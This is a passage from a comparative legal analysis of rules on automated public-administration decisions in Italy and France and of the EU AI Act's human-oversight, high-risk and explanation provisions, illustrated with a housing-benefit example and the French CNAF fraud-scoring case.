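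The Consiglio di Stato did set conditions. It treated the algorithm as an administrative rule that people had made and a machine merely applied. The authority therefore had to be able to explain the rule in legal terms, and courts had to be able to review it fully, from its design to its input data. The software could not exercise discretion, but the authority could when designing it, as long as the rule provided a reasonable solution for every possible case, "even the most improbable".

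The Italian approach is more permissive than the German one. Section 35a bars full automation wherever there is discretion, whereas the Italian judges allowed an authority to exercise all its discretion in advance. Finland's approach is similar to Italy's, since its processing rules rest partly on an advance assessment by officials. The difficulty arises in improbable cases that the rule's designers overlooked, where an official can stop and think but a program will apply the nearest rule.

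On 13 December 2019 the same section of the court decided another dispute about school postings (judgment no. 8472). This time the judges inferred a "principle of non-exclusivity" from Article 22 of the GDPR. When an automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the process must involve a human who can check, confirm or refute it. The authority with the power to decide must also be able to verify that the result is logical and lawful. A dossier by the Camera dei deputati, Italy's lower house, quotes the judgment at length.

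The dossier reconciles the two judgments by linking the first to decisions without discretion and reading the second as allowing algorithms in discretionary ones. This only partly helps, because the principle as quoted depends on a decision's effects, and a school posting affects a teacher just as much when officials have no discretion. The judges also derived the principle from Article 22 without addressing the exception in its second paragraph. Read strictly, the December judgment requires more human involvement than the GDPR does.

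Later courts have kept the principle. *Le garanzie di conoscibilità degli algoritmi* (Sforna, 2023) discusses a 2022 judgment from Campania that accepts algorithms but requires human control of the procedure. *I procedimenti algoritmici e il diritto di accesso agli atti* (Botti, 2026) reports that the legislature wrote the principle into Article 30 of the 2023 public procurement code. In June 2025 the highest administrative court repeated it in a dispute about farm subsidies, where the court rejected an authority's reason for refusing access to files, which was that a central automated system managed the data. In another 2025 judgment, no. 4857, quoted in *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza* (Benelli, 2025), the court distinguished algorithmic decisions from software that only supports officials, which it considered a traditional use of computers.

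### Article 14 of Italy's AI law

Law 132 of 23 September 2025, in force since 10 October, made Italy the first EU member state with a comprehensive AI law of its own, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025). Article 14 of the official text, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), allows public authorities to use AI only to support the making of administrative acts. They must respect the decision-making power of the person, who "remains solely responsible" for the acts and procedures.

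As worded, Italy's Article 14 restricts AI more strictly than the other three countries' statutes. It makes no exception for simple cases and does not provide for later laws to authorise decisions by AI alone. In Germany, a trained model could in principle stop a tenant's benefit if a legal provision allowed it and the office had no discretion, whereas Article 14 would require a person to make that decision in Italy.

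Article 14 has little effect on simple rule-based systems. Law 132 takes its definition of AI from the AI Act, and on the European Commission's reading of that definition, a program that only compares income with a ceiling falls outside Article 14, even if it stops thousands of benefits a day. An administrative court in Milan also described AI narrowly in 2021. In the passage Benelli quotes, the court's examples are systems that learn from experience, process natural language or recognise faces.

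Case law fills some of this gap. The June 2025 judgment applied its principles to everything from algorithms to machine learning, so the tenant could still invoke non-exclusivity against the income program. The agency would cite in reply the April 2019 judgment, which encouraged full automation of this kind of decision. The tenant would have the stronger argument based on the wording of the later judgments, but the statute would not settle the matter.

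Article 14 also leaves open what the responsible person has to do. An official can approve two hundred decisions in a morning by clicking and still be legally responsible for them. Botti thinks the official must check the system's proposal, correct it if necessary and explain this in the reasons for the decision, but need not investigate the case again from the beginning, because the software would then only slow the office down. This interpretation is sensible, but the article does not spell it out. The article does require training and other organisational measures, which authorities must finance from their existing budgets.

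Article 3(5) also makes Article 14 harder to enforce, because it provides that the law creates no new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act. An agency could therefore argue that Article 14 adds nothing binding of its own. The better reply is that Article 14 governs how an authority exercises public power, while Article 3(5) concerns duties attached to AI systems. Otherwise it would be hard to see why parliament included Article 14.

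The Italian legislature and government have written clearer rules for courts and workplaces. Article 15 of the same law reserves to a judge every decision on the interpretation of the law, on facts and evidence, and on the measures to adopt. In July 2026 the government sent parliament a draft decree with more detailed protections for workers. According to the explanatory report in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), only a person with the power to re-examine and depart from the system's assessment could take the final decision to hire, discipline or dismiss someone. A dismissal that breached the ban on solely automated decisions would be void. The draft's article on public administration covers recruitment and training, and offers no equivalent protection to a tenant whose benefit stops.

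Article 14 is the strongest of the four statutory rules on who must decide when an authority uses AI. Finland's rule is stronger for someone who wants to contest a decision, because it covers ordinary programs, excludes learned rules and gives a definite right to have a person review the decision for free.

| Rule and date of effect or judgment | What a machine may decide alone | Discretion | Human involvement |
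|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a (1 January 2017) | Acts that another legal provision opens to automation | Rules out full automation, as does a margin of assessment | No right in the section itself |
| Finland, chapter 8b (1 May 2023) | Matters without individual assessment, or where an official has done that part | An official must make any individual assessment | Free review by a person, except where the system grants the claim |
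| Sweden, section 28 (1 July 2018) | Administrative decisions generally | No restriction in the section | No right in the section itself |
| Italy, judgment 2270 (8 April 2019) | Standardised decisions on objective data | Only people may exercise it, when they design the rule | No official needed; full review by a court |
| Italy, judgment 8472 (13 December 2019) | No decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Algorithms may assist | A person able to confirm or refute the result |
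| Italy, Article 14 (10 October 2025) | Nothing, if the system is AI; no rule for simple programs | Makes no difference | A person decides and is solely responsible |

### Is there enough in common for a European minimum?

All four countries allow a program to decide at least some simple cases, although the Italian judgments on this are inconsistent. A common rule requiring an official for every decision would therefore change the law almost everywhere. It could also face a constitutional objection in Italy, where the April 2019 judgment linked automating routine work to the duty of good administration.

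A narrower minimum could require a person to decide wherever the law calls for judgment about someone's individual circumstances. Finland already has such a rule, and Germany has a similar one. Italy reaches a similar result through its courts and, for AI, through Article 14. Sweden has no such rule, so it would have to accept a restriction that its legislature left out of the 2017 Act. The other three would have to agree on a test, since German discretion, Finnish individual assessment and Italian non-exclusivity cover different cases. The Finnish test is probably the best starting point, because it is based on what a case requires, assessed before a machine decides it, regardless of how much discretion the authority formally has.

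The four countries agree less on what kind of system may decide alone. Finland and Italy both prevent a learning system from making the final decision alone, Finland by requiring rules written by a person and Italy by limiting AI to a supporting role. The German and Swedish provisions do not. A right to human review on request would be easier to agree on, but the SCHUFA judgment already requires it for decisions under Article 22 that a national law authorises. A guarantee based on what all four countries must already do would therefore add little to the GDPR, and anything more ambitious would be a new political choice. Four countries are also too few to show what the other member states would accept.

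Even under the Finnish test, a legislature could easily extend automation. Suppose a housing law lets officials continue a benefit in cases of hardship, and parliament replaces that clause with a fixed list of exceptions. A program can check the list, so it may now decide cases that used to need an official, even though the rule on automated decisions has not changed.

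## What conditions did the French Conseil constitutionnel set in 2018?

France restricted fully automated decisions in 1978, long before the EU did. On 12 June 2018, the Conseil constitutionnel upheld a law that loosened this restriction. Its well-known conditions come from its reasoning, where it reviewed the safeguards that parliament had attached to the new power to automate decisions.

### The ban of 1978

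*Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), by the Défenseur des droits, France's public ombudsman, describes the law of 6 January 1978 as a ban on fully automated individual decisions in public administration. It quotes the Senate law committee's report on the original data protection bill, in which the committee did not want computers to bring automatic judgment into matters that often call for nuance.

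By 2018, at least, the wording was narrower than that. *Commentaire, Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), the Conseil constitutionnel's official commentary on a later case, reproduces the version in force before the reform. That version covered decisions with legal effects that rested solely on automated processing meant to profile a person or evaluate aspects of their personality. A program that only compares a tenant's income with a ceiling arguably does neither. But the government called the ban absolute when it proposed to relax it, and gave calculating income tax as an example of work that does not always need a human.

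The CNIL did not read the ban narrowly either. From 2011 the higher education ministry assigned students through a program called Admission post-bac (APB). When a non-selective degree course had too many applicants, the program ranked them by home education district, order of preference and family situation, and broke ties by lottery. It then sent out offers, and the universities had no control over them. In August 2017 the CNIL ordered the ministry to correct several breaches of the 1978 law, including the full automation of these assignments. Applicants who complained had received a standard letter that gave no information about the algorithm.

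### The exception that parliament added

In 2018 France had to adapt the 1978 law to the GDPR, which lets a national law authorise automated decisions. The government used the bill to allow more of these decisions in public administration, particularly where detailed rules already govern large numbers of decisions.

The bill required an authority to keep control of its algorithm. *Amendement n° CL237* (Forteza, 2018) added that the authority must do so in order to be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the system to them. As rapporteur, Forteza reported on the bill for the committee in the lower house. She wanted to stop authorities from making decisions with algorithms that they no longer control and cannot explain, and gave deep learning as an example.

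Her counterpart in the Senate wanted a much narrower exception. *Amendement n° COM-60* (Joissains, 2018) would have allowed fully automated administrative decisions only to apply the law strictly to facts that the authority had established and legally classified by other means. For housing benefit, the agency would first have had to determine what the tenant earned and whether a one-off payment counted as income. The program could then have compared the total with the ceiling. This resembles the Finnish rule on individual assessment.

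Joissains gave three reasons. A program may fail to account for circumstances that its designers did not foresee, so she wanted to limit algorithms to cases that require no judgment. A learning system may set its own criteria and weights, and then nobody can explain its decisions. An authority can also use code to make rules that it should have adopted and published as regulations. She thought this had happened with APB, which ranked applicants on criteria that had a weak legal basis and were not set out in any regulation.

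Joissains' text would also have made a decision void if it did not mention the algorithm. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale proposed to limit that penalty to decisions based solely on an algorithm. The Senate's law committee adopted Joissains' version, but the final law dropped her main restriction. It allowed fully automated administrative decisions in general, with safeguards, whether or not an official had first established the facts.

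### What the senators objected to

On 16 May 2018 a group of senators referred the law to the Conseil constitutionnel before it took effect. According to the Conseil's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), they argued that an authority that decides by algorithm alone gives up its power to assess individual situations. They argued that this violated the guarantee of rights in Article 16 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which is part of French constitutional law.

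The senators also worried about algorithms that learn while in use. If a system can revise the rules it applies, the authority cannot know which rules produced a given decision. Article 21 of the constitution gives the prime minister the power to issue regulations, and the senators argued that the administration would be abandoning that power to software. Regulations also have to be public, and nobody could publish a learning system's rules beforehand. Finally, they argued that the provision either had no legal content or was too complex to understand.

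### Rules and criteria fixed in advance

The judges first held that the government had not handed its rule-making power to a machine. In paragraph 69 they reasoned that the law only lets an authority use an algorithm to assess a person's situation "according to rules and criteria defined in advance" by the body responsible for the processing. The law does not let the authority decide without a legal basis or apply any rules other than the law in force.

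The Conseil's answer on individual judgment was much less favourable to the senators. In the same paragraph, it accepted that an algorithm alone may carry out the "individual assessment" of someone's situation. The decision therefore does not set the German limit on discretion or the Finnish limit on individual assessment, and is closer to the Italian judgment of April 2019. If a housing law allows payments to continue in cases of hardship, a French agency could apparently define hardship in code and let the program apply the definition. A tenant whose hardship fell outside it would have to appeal.

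### Disclosure, appeal and sensitive data

Paragraph 70 lists three conditions for using an algorithm as the sole basis of a decision. The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm and must describe the algorithm's main features to anyone affected who asks. This duty comes from Article L. 311-3-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration, which parliament added in 2016. An implementing rule sets out what the authority has to provide:

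- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- the data it used and where they came from
- the parameters it applied to the person's case and, where relevant, their weights
- the operations it carried out

This list is more demanding than the explanation the EU's Court of Justice required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because it includes the weights. The French duty also covers decision support, since it applies to any individual decision based even partly on an algorithm.

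Article L. 311-3-1 exempts an authority from explaining its use of an algorithm where this would reveal certain secrets, such as those protecting national defence, public security or the prevention of offences. The Conseil added that if an authority cannot disclose how an algorithm works without revealing such a secret, it may not base any individual decision on that algorithm alone. A fraud unit that wants to keep its method confidential therefore needs an official to make the decision.

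The second condition is that the decision must be open to an administrative appeal, which the authority must decide without relying exclusively on the algorithm. If a tenant goes to court, either instead of appealing or afterwards, the judge can require the authority to disclose the algorithm's features. The Conseil did not specify how thoroughly an official must reconsider the case, so an agency could technically comply by having someone look briefly at the same output.

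Third, an authority may not decide by algorithm alone if the processing involves sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health or sexual orientation. The GDPR allows exceptions for such data, but the French provision has none. An authority therefore cannot use an algorithm alone to decide on a disability benefit that depends on medical information.

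The Défenseur des droits points out that the EU's Court of Justice has recently broadened the category of sensitive data to include data that reveal protected information only indirectly. This could reduce the number of decisions that French authorities may automate. But the category omits several characteristics that discrimination law protects, including sex, family situation and economic vulnerability. An agency could exclude all sensitive data and still run a program that treats single parents worse than other claimants.

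### Keeping control of the system

Paragraph 71 also requires the authority to master the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, "in detail and in an intelligible form" (Forteza's wording), how it applied the system to them. The judges concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules cannot be the sole basis of a decision "without the control and validation" of the authority.

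The judges excluded only those learning systems that change without the authority's control and approval. An agency could let a model propose new weights each month, test them, and use them once an official has approved them. The agency would still have to be able to explain the approved version to a tenant, and approval by someone who does not understand the new weights would be hard to describe as control.

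### The three housing-benefit decisions, and a frozen model

French law allows version A, the simple income check, if the agency's letter mentions the algorithm and an official decides any appeal. A statute sets the income ceiling, income is not sensitive data, and the check can be explained briefly.

In Version B, an official confirms a risk score, so the conditions for relying exclusively on an algorithm formally do not apply. The tenant is still entitled to the notice and, on request, to the explanation. If the official approves every score without checking it, the tenant has a good argument under the SCHUFA judgment that the score was the real decision. The Défenseur des droits has asked whether the French provision needs clarifying after that judgment.

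Version C fails. The model revises its own rules, and nobody in the agency has approved the ones it applied.

It is less clear whether the conditions allow a model that an agency trains on past cases and then freezes, so that it applies the same weights to everyone until the agency replaces it. Such a model does not revise its own rules, and the agency has fixed those rules in advance, even though a statistical procedure, not an official, produced the weights. The duty to explain is harder to meet. The agency could probably meet it with a logistic regression, but hardly with a deep neural network, and Forteza's stated aim counts against allowing one. In its 2020 commentary, the Conseil described the duty more loosely, as excluding "self-learning algorithms". That could mean any trained model, but the sentence the commentary quotes in support is only about algorithms that can revise their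 own rules.

Paragraph 69 is probably the greater obstacle. An authority may apply only the law in force, and in the example the law bases the benefit on income, not on whether a tenant resembles people who lost it in the past. A frozen risk model therefore could not lawfully stop the payment by itself, even if the agency could explain every weight. Such a model is more likely to be lawful where the law lets the authority choose its own criteria, for instance when ranking applications for a limited number of nursery places.

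### Requirements of the constitution, or of the statute?

Parliament wrote most of these conditions, though they are commonly attributed to the Conseil. The decision can be read as describing safeguards that happened to be in the law, or as stating what the constitution requires.

The operative part of the decision suggests that the Conseil was describing the law's safeguards. It declares the provision constitutional without attaching a reservation of interpretation, which the Conseil uses to uphold a text only on condition that authorities read it in a certain way. Paragraph 70 takes its conditions from existing legislation, and paragraph 71 restates the new law's duty to explain. The judges also drew from the statute the two rules that go beyond its wording, on secrecy and on self-revising algorithms. If parliament rewrote the duty to explain, the rule on self-revising algorithms would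 lose its basis in the text. The 2020 commentary fits this reading, as it refers to what the law guaranteed and to safeguards that the Conseil "took into account".

But the safeguards were also the reason the judges upheld the law. In paragraph 72 they found that parliament had defined "appropriate guarantees" for people's rights and freedoms, and therefore rejected the complaint under Article 16 of the 1789 Declaration. The commentary likewise treats the safeguards as justifying that result. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Dossier documentaire, Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), the case file for the later decision, lists the 2018 ruling under the heading "guarantee of rights". The judges would quite possibly have struck down a law that let a program decide alone, with no explanation and no appeal to a person.

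The constitution seems to require appropriate safeguards for fully automated decisions, but the 2018 decision does not establish that it requires these particular ones. For example, the judges never considered whether the law would have been valid without the exclusion of sensitive data, or with a yearly audit instead of the right to an explanation. Which conditions a later statute could drop therefore depends on which ones a court would consider essential.

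According to the Institut national de la consommation, an ordinance of 12 December 2018 rewrote the 1978 law. The rules on automated decisions are now in Article 47. According to the Défenseur des droits, fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects are still prohibited in principle. The exception for individual administrative decisions still depends on the safeguards that the Conseil reviewed.

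### The 2020 decision on university admissions

The Conseil did attach a reservation in its next important case on public algorithms, decision 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020. The case was about Parcoursup, the platform that replaced APB in 2018. Universities now rank applicants themselves, and many use software for this. A special provision exempted them from the ordinary disclosure rules to keep their deliberations secret. Only rejected applicants could ask about the criteria, and only those used in their own case. UNEF, a national students' union, had asked two universities for their algorithms and source code, and both had refused.

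The Conseil recognised for the first time a constitutional right of access to administrative documents. It based this right on Article 15 of the 1789 Declaration, which entitles society to hold public officials to account. Parliament may limit the right in the general interest if the limits are proportionate. The judges accepted protecting the secrecy of deliberations as a legitimate aim, but found it disproportionate to keep the criteria from third parties once the admissions round was over. They upheld the provision on condition that each institution publishes, after the round, the criteria it used and, where relevant, how far it used algorithms.

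That obligation is a constitutional requirement, while it is unclear whether the 2018 conditions are. However, the obligation secures transparency and does not require a human decision. The judges treated human involvement as one of the safeguards that made the restriction acceptable. They noted that a university may not decide exclusively by algorithm, because a committee and then the head of the institution must assess each application's merits. They derived this from the education legislation, so the 2020 decision does not create a constitutional right to a human decision either.

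The judges were describing the law, and practice may have differed. About half of all courses used the ministry's decision-support tool in 2019, according to the platform's ethics and scientific committee. The tool is a spreadsheet that weights marks and teachers' assessments, with a compulsory column for the admissions committee's own evaluation. The ethics committee saw it as an aid that produces a first ranking. However, the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, found in February 2020 that admissions committees were working in an increasingly automated way, and it recommended repealing the secrecy provision.

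A first ranking can greatly affect who gets in. Sciences Po Bordeaux built its own algorithm, which compares an applicant's marks with the class average and favours pupils on scholarships. The Défenseur des droits reports that 12% of the applicants the algorithm rated as admissible in 2023 held scholarships, compared with 5% under the ministry's tool. People chose the criteria for both tools. An admissions committee could examine every file and still mostly follow whichever ranking it started from.

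### What is known about compliance

There is little systematic evidence on whether French authorities follow the rules on automated decisions. The Défenseur des droits receives few complaints about them, but does not see this as reassuring, because people who cannot see how an authority reached a decision, or whether a program was involved, tend to contest the result instead. In 2024, more than five years after the reform, it thought it was time to review how the safeguards work in practice, and it questioned how meaningful human intervention is in decisions that authorities describe as only partly automated.

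The use of algorithms is growing in social security. The Défenseur des droits' *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026) describes their use against benefit fraud as uneven but strongly encouraged.

The most important test so far is a case before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The national family benefits fund, CNAF, gives each claimant a risk score and uses it to choose whom to check. Every month the algorithm analyses the personal data of more than 32 million people, according to the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026). On 15 October 2024 fifteen organisations led by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association, asked the court to stop the system, relying on data protection law and the prohibition of discrimination. Amnesty International's *France* (2024) objects in particular to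 how the scoring treats marginalised people, such as those with disabilities and single parents. The complaint, published by Amnesty International (2024), formally challenges the CNAF director's refusal, implied by silence, to withdraw the system.

The score selects people for a check and does not itself stop anyone's benefit. The agency may or may not change their payments after the check, so CNAF's system intervenes earlier than the one in version B. Much may depend on whether selection already counts as a decision that significantly affects someone. Joissains' proposal would have settled this in the agency's favour, because it expressly allowed automated acts in inspections and investigations. Since SCHUFA, the claimants have had a stronger argument, although a score that leads to a check is further from the final outcome than one that leads a bank to refuse a loan.

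The rule on secrecy could also affect CNAF. In a submission of 20 January 2026, CNAF defended keeping the source code of its current algorithm secret. La Quadrature du Net (2026) replied that the fund had published a new version on its website five days earlier and put it into use that same month, without mentioning this to the court. If the judges treated selection for a check as a fully automated decision, winning the argument for secrecy could work against CNAF under the 2018 ruling. CNAF could answer that the ruling concerns an algorithm's operating principles, which it can describe without releasing the code.

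Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026, including the trade union confederation CGT and the European network EDRi. The Défenseur des droits has also made submissions. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reported that the written phase would close at the end of January, with a public hearing expected in the spring. The coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, according to Solidaires (2026), one of the unions involved. A ruling by that court on whether selecting someone for a check is an automated decision would apply to benefit agencies throughout the EU.

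## What do the human-oversight rules of the EU AI Act require?

The AI Act works largely like a product-safety law. It places duties on the supplier of an AI system (the provider) and on the organisation that uses it (the deployer). The strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. If a benefits agency buys a risk model, the supplier is the provider and the agency is the deployer; an agency that builds its own model is both. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the duties for public uses such as benefits to 2 December 2027.

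### From the supplier to the official

Article 14(1), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the software or specify ones for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider of a benefits model might make it show which facts raised a tenant's score, and might instruct officials to confirm every refusal.

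Article 14(4), in the copy of the Act in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
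- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt, for instance with a stop button

The provider must make these things possible "as appropriate and proportionate". The paragraph does not specify how often overseers should override a result, so a system could comply even if they never did.

Under Article 26, the agency, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, the Commission's original 2021 proposal required less.

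The list of what overseers need resembles the AEPD's test for meaningful human involvement but omits time. A lawyer could argue that an official with twenty seconds per case lacks the necessary support, but the Act has no more precise rule for an inspector to apply. Article 26 also lets the agency organise its own staff, so the agency could assign oversight to a few specialists who watch error rates for the whole country, while the officials who confirm individual scores have no oversight role.

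Technical standards may eventually settle some of this. A system that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one drawn up at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that separate guidance will follow on the high-risk duties. Whoever drafts these texts may in effect decide whether an overseer has to look at individual cases. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)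 called for more openness in how the standards are made.

### Which public decisions count as high-risk

For public decisions, a use of AI is high-risk if it is on the closed list in Annex III, which covers eight areas. The European Commission's non-binding draft guidelines explain the list with examples. The table covers the four areas most relevant to public authorities.

| Area | High-risk uses | Uses outside that entry |
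|---|---|---|
| Benefits and services | Assessing eligibility; granting, refusing, reducing, stopping or reclaiming a benefit | Tax remission; choosing which official handles a claim |
| Migration and borders | Lie detectors; assessing the risk a person poses; helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications; identifying people | Verifying travel documents |
| Policing | Assessing the risk that someone will offend or become a victim; evaluating evidence; lie detectors; profiling in investigations | Ordinary tax and customs administration; predicting which places will see crime |
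| Courts | Helping judges to research and interpret facts and law, and to apply the law | Purely administrative support |

The Commission names housing benefit among the benefits covered. University admissions are also on the list, under education.

Human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the high-risk list, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR stops applying once an official has a real say in the outcome. In the Commission's example, a system flags applications for sickness benefits as possibly fraudulent, and a case handler then takes over. The system is still high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The same reasoning would probably cover CNAF's scoring of French claimants, as long as its algorithm meets the Act's definition of AI. Nobody would first have to prove that selecting someone for a check is itself a decision.

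However, the list has large gaps, with no entry for building permits or most other licences. According to a recital in the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, biased tools for scoring permit applications can restrict people's rights or keep certain groups from public services, yet the recital gives these tools as an example of AI systems outside the high-risk category. The legislature responded by letting organisations that supply or use such tools process sensitive data to look for bias, but it did not add permits to the list. A tax office that uses AI to select returns for an ordinary audit also falls outside the policing entry, even though an audit can be a considerable burden.

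### The way out in Article 6(3)

A provider can exempt a listed system from the high-risk rules if the system does not materially influence decisions. A system meets this condition under Article 6(3) if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work.

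The provider judges for itself whether one of these grounds applies. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can challenge the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. As long as the exemption stands, the duties in Articles 14, 26 and 27 and the right to an explanation do not apply to the system.

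A system that profiles people can never use this exemption. This excludes most risk scores. Scoring a tenant's reliability from personal data, for example, is profiling. An agency also cannot qualify for the exemption by splitting one scoring system into several harmless-looking parts, because the Commission would assess them together.

The line between exempt and high-risk is finer for tools that help officials read a file. In the Commission's examples, a chatbot is exempt if it tells a case handler the claimant's age, but high-risk if it answers legal questions about the claimant's eligibility. A tool that summarises medical reports is exempt if it only summarises them and the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

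This last example seems too generous. If the summary leaves out the one sentence about how far a claimant can walk, an official who trusts it will never know. The exemption relies on officials going back to the reports, but once the system is exempt, the Act's oversight duties no longer require the agency to make sure they do.

### Two people for a face match

The strictest oversight rule applies to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. It does not cover a gate that only checks a traveller's face against their own passport. Under Article 14(5), as reproduced by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it.

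The second sentence of the paragraph exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. These are the areas where public authorities are most likely to use the technology. The check also covers only identity, so two officers may confirm that the man on the camera is the man in the database without considering whether he should be arrested.

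Two other provisions address the decision itself. Article 5(3) prohibits any decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person and is based solely on the output of real-time remote biometric identification by the police. Article 26(10) applies the same prohibition to police searches of recorded footage. These rules come closest to requiring a human decision. They show that the legislature knew how to write such a requirement, but it wrote none for decisions on benefits, residence permits or university places.

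### What an authority must assess beforehand

Article 27 requires public authorities, and private bodies that provide public services, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most systems listed in Annex III. They must describe how and for how long they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, which specific harms could result and how human oversight will work. They must also explain what they will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain.

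The authority then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results but does not need approval, and Article 27 does not require it to abandon a system after a poor assessment. The 2026 amendment lets authorities reuse relevant parts of their data protection impact assessments and tells the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, to provide a template questionnaire. These changes will save work, but a form also makes it easier to describe oversight in generic phrases.

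The assessment may be most useful as evidence. If an agency wrote in 2028 that officials would open every file before a refusal, an inspector could check that promise against the system's logs, which the agency must keep for at least six months. A tenant does not take part in the assessment, and Article 27 gives her no right to demand a different oversight arrangement.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

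Article 86, also reproduced by DATUREX, gives a right directly to the person affected. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

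Unlike the GDPR's duty to explain a system's logic, this right also covers systems that only support a human decision. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and EU or national law can make exceptions to it.

It is also unclear whether the right exists yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives a starting date of 2 August 2026, and the later postponement covers only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which do not include Article 86. But they do include Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, so the agency would argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. A tenant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The agency probably has the better argument, because the list has legal effect only through Article 6.

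### Does oversight plus explanation amount to a human decision?

The Act's oversight provisions regulate AI systems and the organisations that supply and use them. Article 86 gives people a right only to an explanation. The Act therefore contains no general right to have a human make or remake a decision.

One could object that the result is much the same in practice. The agency must have someone competent who can reverse the system's output, and the tenant can get an explanation of the role the system played. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) points out that people often need such an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. An agency that expects to have to explain its decisions may also take more care over them.

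The objection is strongest where the provider's instructions require a person to confirm each refusal. Article 26 obliges the agency to follow those instructions, so the law then requires a human decision when the agency uses that system. But this duty depends on what the provider writes. If the instructions for a later version allow the agency to check only a sample of cases, the duty ends without any change in the law, provided that checking a sample still counts as effective oversight.

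In other cases, the objection treats an overseer's power to intervene as a duty to examine every case. Suppose an agency's system refuses 10,000 claims a month. A trained overseer checks the error rate every week, examines 100 of the refusals and can stop the system at any time. This could well be proportionate oversight, but no official has considered the other 9,900 claims.

Those claimants cannot use the Act to make the overseer open their files. They can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, but it only examines breaches of the Act and does not decide whether a claimant should receive housing benefit. An accurate explanation under Article 86 might be only that the system assessed the claim and no person did. That would help a claimant rely on Article 22 of the GDPR or on national administrative law, and any right to a human decision would have to come from those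 laws.

### What the Act forbids outright

Article 5 bans certain uses of AI, and most of its bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Public authorities may not use AI for social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. Nor may they use it to predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. Police may use real-time remote biometric identification in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding missing people.

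Unlike oversight, a ban protects people whether or not they ask for protection, and however alert the official is. If a city cut tenants' housing benefit because a model gave them a low score for their behaviour in unrelated parts of life, the cuts would be unlawful even if an official signed each one.

Human involvement matters more in the ban on crime prediction, which does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. A high-risk system can also closely resemble a banned one. The Commission gives the example of a scoring system for social housing or unemployment benefits that uses demographic, behavioural and financial data to predict fraud or long-term dependency. It classes this system as high-risk, assuming that it does not amount to prohibited social scoring.

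The two lists also differ in who can shorten them. Removing a ban from Article 5 requires new legislation by the European Parliament and the Council. The Commission can remove a use from Annex III through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend. Under Article 7(3), the Commission may do so only if the systems no longer pose significant risks and the overall level of protection under EU law does not fall. The second condition is a small non-regression clause, but it binds only the Commission. Parliament and the Council could delete the use or the clause by amending the Act.

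### Systems that authorities already use

Many public authorities will have bought their systems before the high-risk rules apply. Under Article 111(2), as amended in 2026, the Act generally applies to those systems only if their design changes significantly after the starting date. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. The bans in Article 5 apply to both old and new systems.

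An agency that introduces a risk model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without following Articles 14 and 26. If it introduced the model a month later, the duties would apply immediately, which gives agencies a reason to hurry. A recital in the amendment extends this grace period to later copies of the same type and model. A second agency could start using an unchanged copy in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

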